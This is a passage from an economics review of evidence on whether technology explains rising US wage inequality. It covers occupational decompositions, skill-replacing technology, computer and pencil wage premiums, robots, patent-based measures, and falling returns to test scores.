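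Such sorting seems to matter in practice. Adermon, Ek and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Occupational Wage Growth*, follow Swedish workers who stayed in the same occupation between 1996 and 2013. These workers' pay grew more in occupations that already paid well, which widened the gaps between occupations, but changes in who worked in each occupation partly hid the widening. Occupations had appeared to play only a small role in simple decompositions of the Swedish data. The equivalent US estimates are too imprecise to show whether the same happened there.

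### Composition and tasks

In the two-group example, the average variance inside the groups rises from 0.225 to 0.275. Half of that rise would have happened without any change in pay, because graduates' wages vary more and there are more graduates. In *Increasing Residual Wage Inequality* (2006), Lemieux found that this composition effect explained a large part of the growth in US residual inequality between 1973 and 2003, as the workforce became more educated and more experienced. He also found that the survey behind much of the earlier work exaggerated the growth, because it did not directly record the hourly wages of people paid by the hour. He concluded that the residuals gave little evidence of a general rise in demand for skill, but Autor, Katz and Kearney disputed this.

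Lemieux's result weakens one argument for skill-biased technological change but has little bearing on automation, which is predicted mainly to affect particular jobs. In *Occupational Tasks and Changes in the Wage Structure*, Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux (2014) study such effects by scoring occupations on what people do in them, using O*NET, a US database of job descriptions. They find that technological change and the decline of unions were central to changes in the wage distribution in the 1980s and 1990s, and that offshorability, the ease of moving a job abroad, became important from the 1990s.

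An early draft by Firpo and colleagues compared wages in 1983–85 with those in 2000–02 and found that changes in the pay for tasks explained much of why wages grew faster at both ends of the distribution than in the middle. In the 2011 version, they attribute the polarization of the 1990s to changes in pay both between and within occupations.

These results support technology as a cause, but they don't clearly favor automation or skill-biased change. The scores describe what a job involves, not which machines the employer bought. If pay falls in jobs with many routine tasks and rises in jobs that involve a lot of analysis, machines may have replaced workers who did routine tasks, or better tools may have made the analysts more productive.

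*New technologies and the rise of wage inequality* (Sebastian, Salas-Rojo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how task displacement changed the average pay of groups of Spanish workers, then removes that effect from the whole wage distribution. It finds that the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, would have been 21.5 percent lower in 2019 without the displacement since 2000. This figure cannot be applied to the United States, where inequality began to rise two decades earlier. Because the method starts from group averages, it would also miss technology's effects on the spread of pay within a group.

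### How much occupations explain

If technology works by changing the demand for particular jobs, occupations should explain much of the rise in inequality. Lawrence Mishel, John Schmitt and Heidi Shierholz argued in 2013 that occupations do not. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank in Washington, published their paper, *Don't Blame the Robots*. The paper uses the reweighting method to estimate how pay gaps would have changed if the shares of workers in more than 250 occupations had stayed the same. The table gives the actual changes and the part due to the changing mix of occupations, in log points.

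| Pay gap | Workers | Years | Change | Due to the mix of occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/10 | Men | 1979–1989 | +4.4 | −3.1 |
| 50/10 | Women | 1979–1989 | +25.5 | +2.0 |
| 50/10 | Women | 1989–2000 | −5.5 | +0.7 |
| 50/10 | Women | 2000–2007 | +4.9 | +4.4 |
| 90/50 | Men | 1979–1989 | +10.7 | +0.8 |
| 90/50 | Men | 1989–2000 | +8.4 | +1.0 |
| 90/50 | Women | 1989–2000 | +8.0 | +3.4 |

In most rows, the shift of employment between occupations explains little or works in the wrong direction. This is strong evidence against the simple story that middle-wage jobs disappeared and their workers moved to the two ends of the pay scale. But the calculation changes only the number of people in each occupation. If robots had lowered every machinist's wage without reducing the number of machinists, the last column would not show it.

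EPI also found that between 1989 and 2000, occupations accounted for 32.7 percent of the rise in the variance of men's wages, beyond what age, race, region and marital status could explain. The share was 17.0 percent from 2000 to 2007, and below 10 percent for women in both periods. Changes in an occupation's share of employment explained about 1 percent of the differences in wage growth across occupations in the 1980s, and no more later. If demand had driven both employment and pay, pay should have grown fastest in the occupations where employment grew fastest. But sorting could hide part of that link, because growing occupations often take in less experienced or less able workers, who lower average pay.

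In *Is Employment Polarization Informative about Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?*, Hunt and Nunn (2019) calculate that 86 percent of the rise in the variance of log hourly wages from 1973 to 2018 occurred within detailed occupations. They also show that an occupation's average wage is a poor guide to what its workers earn. In 1983, only 3 of 330 occupations had an average wage at or below the 10th percentile of individual wages. Workers who earned slightly less than the median were spread almost evenly across high-paying and low-paying occupations.

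Hunt and Nunn, in a paper revised in 2022, find little sign of polarization when they sort people by their own wages. They divide workers into four bands of real wages, with fixed limits set so that each band held a quarter of workers in 1979. By 2018 the top band held 35 percent and the bottom band 18 percent, so the middle shrank mainly because people moved up. They find that low-wage occupations gained employment share only between 2002 and 2012. The growth that other economists had found in the 1990s came from a change in the official list of occupations. Hunt and Nunn argue that growth beginning in 2002 came too late for computers to explain both the polarization of jobs and the rise in wage inequality. They accept that computers and automation may have increased inequality, but they do not think this can be shown by comparing occupations.

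The 86 percent depends partly on how economists measure average pay. Erosa, Fuster and colleagues (2025), in *Labor Market Polarization and Inequality*, find that changes in occupations' average pay and employment account for 58 percent of the rise in variance among men aged 25 to 61 between about 1980 and 2010. That would leave only 42 percent inside occupations. Their sample is different, but they also take the log of an occupation's average wage, whereas the usual decomposition averages the logs. If two workers earn $20 each, both measures correspond to $20. If one earns $10 and the other $40, the average of the logs still corresponds to $20, but the log of the average corresponds to $25. On their measure, growing inequality inside an occupation can therefore look like a rise in its average pay.

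Erosa and colleagues build a model in which people choose among nine occupations according to their skills and tastes. In the model, changes in demand for occupations greatly affect employment but by themselves would slightly reduce inequality. Almost all of the rise in inequality comes from a wider spread of productivity among people in the same occupation. This matches Hunt and Nunn's finding about where inequality grew, but the model does not explain why the spread widened. Technology could be the cause if, for instance, new software helps the best lawyers more than others.

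Ripple effects are another reason why occupations could explain little even if automation mattered a lot, since they narrow the pay gaps between occupations.

### Skill-replacing technology

Danieli agrees that inequality changed mostly within occupations and proposes a technological cause. Suppose two skilled clerks earn $24 an hour and two less skilled ones earn $16. New software takes over the part of the work that required skill, so the skilled clerks' pay falls to $21 and the others' rises to $19. Average pay is still $20, so comparing averages across occupations would show no effect, even though the software cut the gap between the clerks from $8 to $2.

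In the formal model, each person has a level of skill, *θ*, and chooses among three kinds of work. Skill raises pay slowly in manual jobs, faster in routine jobs and fastest in abstract jobs such as management. The least skilled people therefore do manual work, the most skilled do abstract work, and those in between do routine work. A better technology, *τ*, makes everyone in routine jobs more productive. The important quantity is how it changes the value of skill in those jobs,

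*ε* = ∂² log *φ* / ∂*θ*∂*τ*

where *φ* is a routine worker's output. If *ε* is zero, all routine workers gain the same percentage of output, and technology does not change pay gaps among them. If *ε* is positive, the gaps widen. If *ε* is negative, technology replaces skill, and the gaps shrink.

Routine workers as a whole can still lose when their output rises. In the model, the three kinds of work are hard to substitute for one another, so extra routine output lowers both its price and the share of income that goes to routine work. Danieli shows that skill replacement can arise from automation as the task model defines it. If machines take over a task that needed more skill than the rest of the job, *ε* is negative, and the effects of automation appear inside the occupation.

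The model predicts that the best-paid routine workers lose most at first. In the 1980s, many of them earned about the median wage, so the middle of the distribution fell behind both ends. Some of these workers leave for abstract jobs, and fewer people like them enter routine ones. Eventually skill is worth less in routine jobs than in manual jobs, and routine work attracts the least skilled. Further technological progress then lowers wages near the bottom, and inequality in the lower half can grow again. One continuing technological change could thus explain why the 50/10 gap narrowed in the 1990s and widened after 2000.

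### Following the same workers from 1980 to 2017

Danieli tests the model with the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that interviews the same Americans over many years. The wage equation is

log wage = occupation-and-year effect + *α* × skill + effect of experience + error

Here *α* is the return to skill, which can vary by year and between manual, routine and abstract jobs. Danieli treats each worker's skill as fixed and estimates it from that person's wages over the whole period. Because a few interviews give only a rough estimate, Danieli uses years of schooling to average out the errors across many people. The trend in *α* for routine jobs comes almost entirely from people who stay in them, so the departure of skilled workers cannot by itself explain a fall in *α*.

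Between 1987 and 2017, the return to skill fell by more than half in routine jobs, fell much less in abstract jobs, and hardly changed in manual jobs. During the 1990s, the return in routine jobs dropped below the return in manual jobs, as the model predicts.

The average skill of workers in routine jobs also fell steadily from the early 1980s, when it was close to that of the workforce as a whole. If routine workers in 2017 had been as skilled as those in 1980, their wages would have been about 6 percent higher. Most of this decline came from new entrants. Almost half of the middle-skilled people who entered work in the early 1980s took routine jobs, compared with about a third after 2010.

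These results are hard to explain if technology lowered the pay of all routine workers by the same percentage. The timing fits less well, because the average skill of routine workers fell below that of manual workers only in 2015, long after inequality in the lower half of the wage distribution had begun to rise. Danieli argues that by 2010 few people with mid-level wages still held routine jobs, so technology no longer lowered wages in the middle of the distribution.

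### Decomposing skewness

To measure how much this mechanism matters, Danieli needed a method that allows inequality inside occupations to change. The solution is to decompose skewness, which rises as wages polarize. After dividing log wages by their standard deviation, skewness splits exactly into

average skewness inside occupations + skewness of occupations' average pay + 3 × Cov(average pay, variance of pay)

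The last term, the correlation component, is large when pay varies widely within well-paid occupations and much less within low-paid ones. It rises if pay becomes more equal among cashiers and less equal among managers, even if the average cashier and the average manager earn the same as before.

| Component | 1992 | 2002 | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewness inside occupations | 0.033 | 0.040 | 6.6% |
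| Average pay of occupations | −0.042 | −0.028 | 14.9% |
| Correlation of average pay and inequality | 0.103 | 0.178 | 78.5% |
| Total skewness | 0.095 | 0.190 | 100% |

If technology had lowered the pay of all routine workers by the same proportion, most of the rise should have come from changes in the average pay of occupations, but these contribute only 15 percent. When Danieli holds each occupation's size and average pay at their 1992 values, changes in inequality within occupations are enough to reproduce the whole rise in the correlation component.

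Danieli argues that earlier decompositions gave technology too small a role in polarization because they captured the fall in average routine pay but not its interaction with unrecorded skill. The criticism is fair for decompositions that treat pay changes as uniform inside an occupation. It is less fair to Firpo and colleagues, who found changes inside occupations and connected them to technology, although their regressions could not fully measure how much those changes contributed to polarization.

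### How much of this is skill replacement

The 93 percent that Danieli attributes to skill-replacing technology is the sum of the last two components, average pay (14.9 percent) and the correlation (78.5 percent). It includes every part of the rise in skewness that has any connection to occupations, so it is an upper limit on the mechanism's contribution. The average pay component could instead reflect a uniform fall in demand for routine workers. The correlation component is also somewhat imprecise. Two standard errors either way put its share between about 60 and 95 percent, taking the total rise as given.

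Low-paid and high-paid occupations contribute about equally to the correlation component. The compression of pay in low-paid jobs, most of it in routine ones, fits skill replacement well. The growing inequality in high-paid jobs is more ambiguous. In Danieli's model, it arises because less skilled people move into abstract work, but standard SBTC could also produce it if new tools help the most skilled managers and engineers more than the rest.

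The figures cover only 1992 to 2002, because changes in the list of occupations make longer comparisons unreliable. They explain the polarization of the 1990s but not the renewed growth of inequality in the lower half of the distribution after 2000, when skewness and its components were roughly stable. For that period, support for the theory comes from the panel estimates.

Institutions such as minimum wages and unions could also have compressed pay in low-paid occupations. Danieli objects that these should have affected industries and education groups as much as occupations, whereas decompositions by industry or education leave far more of the rise unexplained. It is also unclear why a minimum wage would compress pay more in routine jobs than in equally low-paid service jobs. But cashiers contribute more than any other occupation to the change, and their pay is low enough that the 1996 and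 1997 increases in the federal minimum wage could have affected it. Danieli drops the lowest and highest 5 percent of wages to reduce data errors, which removes many of the workers whom a minimum wage affects directly, but not those paid slightly above it.

Lost rents are a more direct rival explanation, since they would also make pay within routine occupations more equal. A well-paid routine worker who changes occupation should keep the pay advantage if it came from skill, but lose it if it came from a rent. Danieli finds that people who earned more than their colleagues in one occupation tended to do so in the next, which favors skill. However, the test includes only people who changed occupation, and workers with large rents have the most reason to stay.

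## Evidence from observed technologies: computers, robots and patents

Danieli, like most economists who decompose the wage distribution, infers technological change from its likely effects, because the surveys record jobs and wages but not the machines people use. Other economists measure technology more directly. They find out who uses a computer, where factories install robots, or which tasks a new patent describes, and then compare the pay of affected workers with that of other workers.

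### The pay premium for computer users

The Current Population Survey asked people in October 1984 and October 1989 whether they used a computer at work. The share of workers who did rose from 25 to 37 percent, and by 1993 it was close to half, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research digest *How Has Computer Use Changed the Labor Market?* Krueger (1991), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, compared the wages of users and non-users. Users earned 38 percent more in 1989. The difference was 21 percent among workers with the same education, experience, sex and union status, and 11 percent among those who also worked in the same detailed occupation and industry.

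Such a premium widens the wage gap between college graduates and other workers because graduates use computers more. In 1984 they were 22 percentage points more likely than high-school graduates to use one at work. With a premium of 17 log points, this difference raised their average wage by about 3.7 log points relative to that of high-school graduates. By 1989 the difference in use was 29 percentage points and the premium was almost 19 log points, which raised their relative wage by about 5.4 log points. Computers would therefore have added a little under 2 log points to the gap in five years. Over the same years, the return to schooling in Krueger's regressions rose from 7.6 to 8.6 percent per year of education, or about 4 log points for four years of college. By this rough calculation, computers explain around 40 percent of the rise. Krueger's own estimates range from one third to one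 half.

Krueger also responded to economists who doubted that technology could matter when productivity was growing so slowly. If computers make their users 10 to 15 percent more productive, and 35 percent of workers use one, average wages rise by only 3.5 to 5.3 percent, which would be hard to see in national data if spread over a decade. But this calculation assumes that users receive the full value of their extra output. In the two-skill model they receive only part of it, so productivity would have to rise much more to produce the same wage gain.

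Employers may give computers to their best workers, who would earn more anyway, and Krueger tried several ways to rule out this explanation. In 1989, people who used a computer only at work earned about 18 log points more than people who used none, while those who used one only at home earned 7 log points more. Secretaries with a computer earned about 9 percent more than secretaries without one. Among young high-school graduates in another survey, the premium for using a computer was about 11 log points whether or not the regression included test scores and grades.

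However, the computer task with the highest wage premium was electronic mail, and Krueger attributes that premium to the use of e-mail by senior executives. Sending e-mail takes little skill, so the premium must come largely from who the users were. *Computers and the Wage Structure*, a later critique based on different data, also concludes that measured returns to computer use are too high.

### The same premium for pencils

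In the best-known criticism, *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited* (1997), John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke used a German survey that asked workers about many tools besides computers. They found a wage premium for computer use very similar to the American one, but also large premiums for using calculators, telephones or pencils, and for sitting down at work.

Almost everyone can use a pencil, so employers have no reason to pay extra for that skill. The wage premium for pencil users must reflect something else, probably that they hold office jobs and have abilities that the survey didn't record. The premium for computer users may arise in the same way. Computer skills may still have raised wages, but the size of Krueger's premium is weak evidence of their value, and his estimate of how much computers raised the return to schooling depends on that premium.

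Spitz-Oener (2007) repeated the test in *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited*, using the 1998–99 round of the German survey. The pencil premium had disappeared and telephone users now earned less than others, but computer users still earned around 15 percent more when the regression included all the tools. The published version, *Returns to pencil use revisited* (Spitz-Oener 2008), puts the computer premium at 8 to 15 percent. However, workers who used calculators or sat down at work still earned more, so the regression was still picking up the kind of job people held.

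Spitz-Oener argues that computers changed their users' work. Between 1979 and 1998–99, computer users shifted toward analysis and dealing with people, while pencil users did not. The wage premium for computer use falls by about 30 percent when the regression includes measures of each worker's tasks. Part of the premium may therefore be pay for the tasks that computers leave to workers.

A more basic problem is that computers can change the wage structure even if using them earns no premium, so the premium is not a good measure of their effect, whatever its true size. A manager who does not use a computer may earn more because the accounts now arrive in an hour instead of a week, and this raise narrows the pay gap between users and non-users. A bookkeeper displaced by software appears in the data only as a non-user in another job. Krueger's estimate of one third to one half is therefore neither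 an upper nor a lower limit on the effect of computers on the college premium.

### Measuring what people do at work

To study which work computers take over and which they leave, economists need a record of the tasks in each occupation. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a US government handbook. Its examiners visited workplaces and rated more than 12,000 detailed occupations on 44 scales, such as training time and physical demands. Autor and colleagues chose one scale for each kind of task in their model. They converted the ratings to percentiles of the 1960 workforce, so the average score in 1960 is 50, and tracked how the average changed as people moved between occupations.

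| Kind of task | Rating that represents it | Change in average score, 1970–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine analytic | Mathematics required | +6.8 |
| Nonroutine interactive | Directing, controlling and planning activities | +11.5 |
| Routine cognitive | Working to set limits, tolerances or standards | −8.7 |
| Routine manual | Finger dexterity | −4.3 |

These ratings are rough. For example, finger dexterity is used as a measure of routine work, but surgeons also need it, and surgery is not routine. Most of the results held when Autor and colleagues replaced each rating with a combination of similar ones, but the link between computers and routine cognitive work was then statistically significant only in the 1990s.

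Their model predicts that firms with the most routine work will buy the most computers. Industries whose share of routine tasks was 10 percentage points higher in 1960 ranked 19 percentiles higher in computer use in 1997, although routine work explains only 10 percent of the variation. From the 1970s on, the industries that took up computers fastest also moved furthest from routine to nonroutine tasks. The same industries show no such pattern in the 1960s, before most of them had computers, which makes it less likely that an older trend was responsible.

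Computerizing industries moved people out of routine work even among high-school graduates, so the shift is not just a result of hiring more college graduates. Tasks also changed within occupations, as the examiners found when they re-rated many occupations for the 1991 edition. In 1976, a government guide to careers described secretaries as people who typed, took shorthand and dealt with callers. By 2000, the guide described them as also training new staff and doing research on the internet.

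### From tasks to the demand for graduates

To estimate how much of the growth in demand for graduates these changes explain, Autor and colleagues first measured how the college share of employment varied with the four task scores in the early 1980s. They multiplied these coefficients by the change in tasks predicted from computer use to estimate how many more graduates firms would need. They then divided that number by the total growth in relative demand for graduates, calculated from wages and employment as in Katz and Murphy.

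In the main estimate, the model can explain 60 percent of the growth in demand for college workers from 1970 to 1998. The share linked to computers is 20 to 25 percent if only movement between occupations is counted. For 1980 to 1998, with changes within occupations added, it is 60 to 90 percent. In an earlier draft, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2001) estimated the share for 1970 to 1998 at 30 to 40 percent.

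The higher figures warrant caution. For 1980 to 1998, computerization predicts a rise of 3.7 percentage points per decade in the college share of employment, but all recorded task changes, whatever their cause, predict a rise of only 2.5 points. Either other forces shifted tasks in the opposite direction, or the method overstates the effect of computers. The calculation also treats computer purchases only as a cause, although a firm that has already hired more analysts will buy more computers. Autor and colleagues call the exercise "primarily illustrative."

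In the calculation for 1970 to 1998 based on movement between occupations, the growth of nonroutine cognitive tasks accounts for about three quarters of the extra demand for graduates, and the decline of routine tasks accounts for a quarter. These shares do not separate complementarity from replacement, because in the model both changes follow from the same fall in the price of computers. People who leave routine tasks because a machine does them more cheaply have to do something else, and their new work counts as growth in nonroutine tasks. The result is good evidence that computers changed the mix of work, but it does not show how much of the college premium came from replacing clerks and how much from equipping managers.

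### Places with a lot of routine work

The price of computers fell everywhere in the United States at once, but some places had much more routine work than others. *The Growth of Low Skill Service Jobs* (Autor and Dorn, 2009) uses this difference to compare local labor markets. Places that specialized in routine work adopted more information technology, and their less-skilled workers moved into service jobs such as cleaning and food preparation. These places also attracted more skilled workers, and earnings there grew at the top and the bottom relative to the middle. In the final version, published in 2013, Autor and Dorn attribute the gains at the bottom to consumer demand. As software replaces clerks and goods get cheaper, people spend more on services such as haircuts, which software cannot provide.

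Bosquet, Maarek and Moiteaux (2021), in *Routine-biased technological change and wages by education level*, dispute the claim about workers at the bottom. They study commuting zones, groups of counties in which most people live and work, from 1970 to 2010. To exclude local causes, they predict each zone's loss of routine jobs from its industries and those industries' national trends. Where the share of routine jobs was 5.7 percentage points higher, a typical difference between zones, wages fell over ten years by 3.3 percent for people who had not been to college and 2.5 percent for people with some college. Those with four years of college or more lost little or nothing.

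More than 80 percent of these losses for people with some college, and more than 90 percent for people with none, occurred within occupations and industries rather than through moves to worse jobs. Even people in service jobs lost, which fits the ripple effects in the task model better than it fits rising demand for services such as haircuts. The similar losses for the two groups also raise a problem for the usual practice of counting a person with some college as partly a college graduate.

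These estimates come closer to testing automation than the computer premium does, because they include people who never used the technology. But Bosquet and colleagues measure how many routine jobs disappeared, not the machines themselves. Routine jobs also disappear when a factory moves to Mexico, and an industry's national figures do not show where the work went.

### Industrial robots

Robots avoid that ambiguity because they are machines that somebody has counted. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compare 722 commuting zones between 1990 and 2007, using an industry federation's records of robot installations. They define a zone's exposure roughly as

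exposure = sum over industries of (industry's initial share of local employment × robots added per thousand workers in that industry)

with an adjustment for industries that were growing anyway. A zone with 10 percent of its workers in an industry that added 20 robots per thousand workers gets 2 from that industry. American factories might have bought robots for reasons that also affected local wages, such as a strong union. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predict US adoption from the robots that the same industries installed in Europe.

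Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowered a commuting zone's wages by 0.77 percent relative to other zones, and the share of its adults with a job by 0.39 percentage points. The national losses should be smaller, because other zones benefit when goods made with robots become cheaper. Using a model of trade between zones, they estimate that wages fell by 0.42 percent nationally and the share of adults with a job by 0.2 points. These national estimates depend on the model being right as well as on the direct comparison of zones used for the local estimates.

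The United States added about one robot per thousand workers over this period, so robots lowered average wages by roughly 0.4 percent. If workers without a degree earned half of all wages and bore the whole loss, their pay would fall by about 0.8 percent, which is small beside the 25-log-point rise in the college premium since 1980. The study is strong evidence that a technology built to replace workers can lower their wages, but industrial robots were too few, and too concentrated in car plants and a few other industries, to explain the national trend. Any larger estimate for automation has to come mostly from software and other machinery, for which no equally clear counts exist, which is why Acemoglu and Restrepo later inferred automation partly from industries' labor shares.

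### Matching patents to jobs

Patents cover software as well as robots, and they describe what an invention does. The economist Michael Webb matched word pairs, such as a verb and its object, in patent titles to the same pairs in descriptions of job tasks. Matching words can confuse a data bank with a savings bank, so Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2023), in *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations*, instead use a language model to compare the meaning of whole patent abstracts with that of task descriptions.

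They checked their method by applying it to robots and software from 1980 to 2010. They estimate that in exposed occupations, robots reduced employment by 9 percent and wages by 4 percent, while software reduced employment by 10 percent and wages by 7 percent. Webb's estimates have the same signs but are larger, perhaps because his method includes patents unrelated to the job. The software results support the view that robots are only one part of automation. However, the estimates measure losses relative to less exposed occupations, and patents don't show whether employers bought the technology.

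A close match between a patent and a task also does not show whether the invention replaces the worker. A patent for a program that finds tumors in scans would match a radiologist's tasks whether the program did the radiologist's job or checked it. In *New Frontiers* (2024), David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller try to separate these cases by comparing each patent with two kinds of text. The first is descriptions of workers' tasks, where a close match counts as automation. The second is the list of titles that the Census Bureau groups under each occupation, which gives more information about what the occupation produces. A close match there counts as augmentation, meaning that the invention makes the workers' output more useful or valuable.

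The same lists of titles can be used to measure new tasks, because the Census Bureau adds titles as new kinds of work appear, such as wind turbine technician in 2010. The study covers 1940 to 2018 and finds that most Americans now work in specialties that didn't exist in 1940. Augmenting inventions led to more new titles in an occupation and raised demand for its workers, while automating inventions did the opposite. Before 1980, much of the new work was in factories and offices and paid middling wages. After 1980, most of it was in the professions, with some in low-paid services.

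This is the most direct evidence so far that the two technological explanations describe different inventions with opposite effects. It also shows that they are hard to separate in practice, because occupations with many automating patents tend to have many augmenting ones too. After 1980 automation reduced demand for labor more strongly than before, while augmentation did not raise it more strongly. Combined with the shift of new work toward the professions, this would widen the college premium by lowering demand for workers without degrees and raising it for graduates. But the study measures demand mainly through an occupation's employment and total wages, which can grow without any rise in hourly pay, so the results do not show how much of the college premium either force explains.

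### What happens to the workers already in the job

In *Technology and Labor Displacement* (2023), Leonid Kogan, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Lawrence Schmidt and Bryan Seegmiller link patents to the earnings records of individual Americans. They too separate labor-saving inventions from labor-augmenting ones. Labor-saving inventions are followed by lower earnings and more job losses for workers of all kinds. Labor-augmenting inventions raise an occupation's employment and total wages, but on average, earnings also grow more slowly for people already working in it, mainly those who are older and better paid.

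A likely reason is that part of a worker's skill is specific to the old way of working. When architects' offices changed from drawing boards to computers, demand for architects may well have grown, but thirty years of practice with a pen lost some of its value. An economist who looked only at average pay would conclude that computers complement architects and miss this loss. The pattern resembles Danieli's skill-replacing technology, except that it can occur in an occupation that gains from the new technology overall.

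The study follows people over a few years and compares them with less exposed workers, so it shows a lot about who loses from change but much less about national wages. New graduates who learned the software at college gain from the same invention that hurts older graduates, whose losses would by themselves reduce the college premium.

### Losing simple tasks or expert ones

In the task model, a group of workers loses pay when it loses tasks to automation. In *Expertise* (2025), Autor and Neil Thompson argue that the effect on an occupation's pay depends on which tasks are automated. If software takes over the simple tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise and fewer people can do it, so pay rises while employment falls. If software takes over the difficult ones, almost anyone can do the rest, so more people enter the occupation and pay falls.

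Autor and Thompson compare the tasks listed for about 300 occupations in 1977 and 2018. They judge how expert a task is from the words in its description rather than from anyone's opinion, assuming that specialized work needs rare words. Wages and employment moved as they predicted. Software took over much of the simple work of accounting clerks, whose numbers fell and whose pay rose. Inventory clerks lost the more demanding work of keeping track of stock to software, and their numbers rose while their pay fell.

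This helps explain why employment often fell but pay did not in occupations with a lot of routine work, a pattern that does not fit easily with the simple account in which automation lowers demand for such workers. It also means that a count of automated tasks can be misleading, because when two occupations lose the same number of tasks, pay may rise in one and fall in the other.

The loss is hard to measure because a change of wording can easily look like a change in the job, as Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon (2026) show in *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth*. They use the same two lists, which contain about 135,000 task descriptions in all. One entry is "Counts bananas." It scores as only weakly similar to "Counts or weighs and bundles items" in a standard text comparison, so a program might treat the task as lost when only its description had become more general.

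After correcting for such cases, they find no clear link between an occupation's wage growth and the tasks added to it or removed from it. Wage growth is linked instead to how many other occupations perform the same tasks. Pay grew more slowly in occupations that lost tasks few others performed, and faster in those that lost common tasks. This fits the argument about expertise, since few occupations perform highly expert tasks. But it also fits Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon's own explanation, that workers whose tasks are common are easier to replace and have less bargaining power.

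Neither study's results translate easily into the national wage structure. Changes in who does a job can also distort these comparisons, since Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon adjust for education, age, sex and race, but not for ability that the census doesn't record. Neither study traces the effects on other workers when clerks who leave compete for other jobs.

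## Evidence from test scores: has cognitive skill become better paid?

Job descriptions show what skills the work requires, but not how skilled the workers are. Two large US surveys give some evidence of workers' skill, because they tested young people's math and reading and then tracked their wages. Most studies of these surveys find that the wage gap between high and low scorers has narrowed. If technology raised the demand for cognitive skill, that gap should have widened, as the gap between graduates and other workers did.

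### Two generations of young workers

The National Longitudinal Survey of Youth began following Americans aged 14 to 22 in 1979 and a second group, aged 12 to 16, in 1997. Both groups took versions of the Armed Forces Qualifying Test. Castex and Dechter (2014), in *The Changing Roles of Education and Ability in Wage Determination*, find that cognitive skill had a 30 to 50 percent larger effect on wages in the 1980s than in the 2000s. Over the same period, the return to education rose.

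*The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (Deming, 2017) compares full-time workers aged 25 to 33 in the late 1980s and early 1990s with workers of the same age in 2004–2012. A test score one standard deviation higher, about the distance from the median to the 84th percentile, was associated with wages 20.3 percent higher in the older cohort and 15.1 percent higher in the younger one. *Toward an Understanding of the Returns to Cognitive Skills Across Cohorts* (Hellerstein, Luo and Urzúa, 2024) repeats the comparison for about 7,400 white men and women aged 25 to 39.

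High scorers stay in school longer, so part of the return to a high score is a return to schooling. Controlling for years of schooling removes that part and leaves the pay gap between high and low scorers with the same schooling. The table shows both parts for the older cohort and then the younger one, in log points per standard deviation of the score.

| Sample | Whole return | Part due to more schooling | Return at the same schooling |
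|---|---|---|---|
| Deming, all full-time workers | 20.3 → 15.1 | 7.4 → 8.3 | 12.9 → 6.8 |
| Hellerstein and colleagues, white men | 19.6 → 13.5 | 7.9 → 8.8 | 11.7 → 4.7 |
| Hellerstein and colleagues, white women | 21.6 → 20.5 | 10.2 → 12.3 | 11.4 → 8.2 |

In all three samples, the wage gain from a high score rose slightly through its effect on schooling but fell a lot among people with the same schooling. For white women, the two changes nearly cancel out, and the small fall in the total wage gain is well within sampling error.

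*Where Do the Returns to Schooling Come From?* (2025) also estimates a higher return to schooling in the younger cohort, where finishing high school raised log annual earnings by 0.675, compared with about 0.40 in the older cohort. Annual earnings depend on hours worked as well as hourly pay, so the return measured in hourly wages may have risen less.

Comparisons covering earlier years found that the return to cognitive skill rose. Catherine Weinberger compared high-school seniors from 1972 and 1992, seven years after they graduated, and found a higher return to math scores in the later group. A 2006 study by Ingram and Neumann, which inferred skill from the tasks of people's occupations, found that the return to math and verbal ability rose substantially between 1971 and 1997. The fall between the two youth surveys may therefore have followed an earlier rise.

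### Are the scores comparable?

The older cohort took the test on paper at ages 15 to 23, while the younger cohort took it at ages 12 to 18 on a computer that chose questions to suit each person. Joseph Altonji, Prashant Bharadwaj and Fabian Lange converted the scores to a common scale and adjusted them for age, and the later studies rely on their conversion. On this scale, the younger cohort has a slightly higher average score but a longer tail of very low scores.

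Hellerstein and colleagues argue that this tail explains the fall in the return for white men. The slope of a regression line is a weighted average of the slopes at different scores, with weights that depend only on the distribution of scores. Suppose pay is unrelated to the score in the lower half of the distribution but rises by 1 log point per test point in the upper half. If the halves count equally, the regression gives a return of 0.5. If a longer lower tail raises the weight of the lower half to 70 percent, the return falls to 0.3, even though nobody's pay has changed.

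When Hellerstein and colleagues apply the older cohort's weights to the younger men, the fall in men's return to test scores disappears. The return is 0.677 log points per test point in the older cohort and 0.689 in the younger. For women, the same adjustment makes the fall larger, with a return of 0.830 in the older cohort and 0.702 in the younger.

Employers nevertheless paid for men's scores differently than before. Among the older men, wages rose with scores in nearly a straight line. In the younger cohort, wages were nearly flat between about the 5th and 20th percentiles of the score, and again near the median, but rose more steeply elsewhere. Because the older men's line is nearly straight, giving them the younger cohort's weights would hardly change their return, and we would probably attribute most of the fall to pay. The result therefore depends on the order of the calculation, as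 it did when economists decomposed the wage distribution. Hellerstein and colleagues conclude that if the return to men's scores fell at all, it fell only in the lower part of the distribution.

Random error in the new test's scores could also produce a flat stretch, because it weakens the link between scores and wages. Hellerstein and colleagues note that the estimated errors are oddly large for low scores in the 1997 survey. But they find the longer tail to some degree in all four parts of the test, and two other surveys of high-school students also show scores becoming more lopsided. Women took the same test, and their return fell much less.

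### From the test to the paycheck

A score at 16 is an imperfect guide to skill at 30. Lochner, Park and Shin (2025), in *The Evolution of Unobserved Skill Returns in the U.S.*, show what a regression of wages on earlier scores measures. Apart from the scale of the test, it is

estimated return = return to current skill × (1 + *g*) × *R*

where *g* is the extra lead that high scorers gain between the test and the wage, as a share of their original lead, and *R* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects skill rather than error. Suppose high scorers in the older cohort extended their lead by 20 percent during their twenties, while those in the younger cohort only kept theirs. The estimated return would then fall by a sixth even if employers paid the same for skill.

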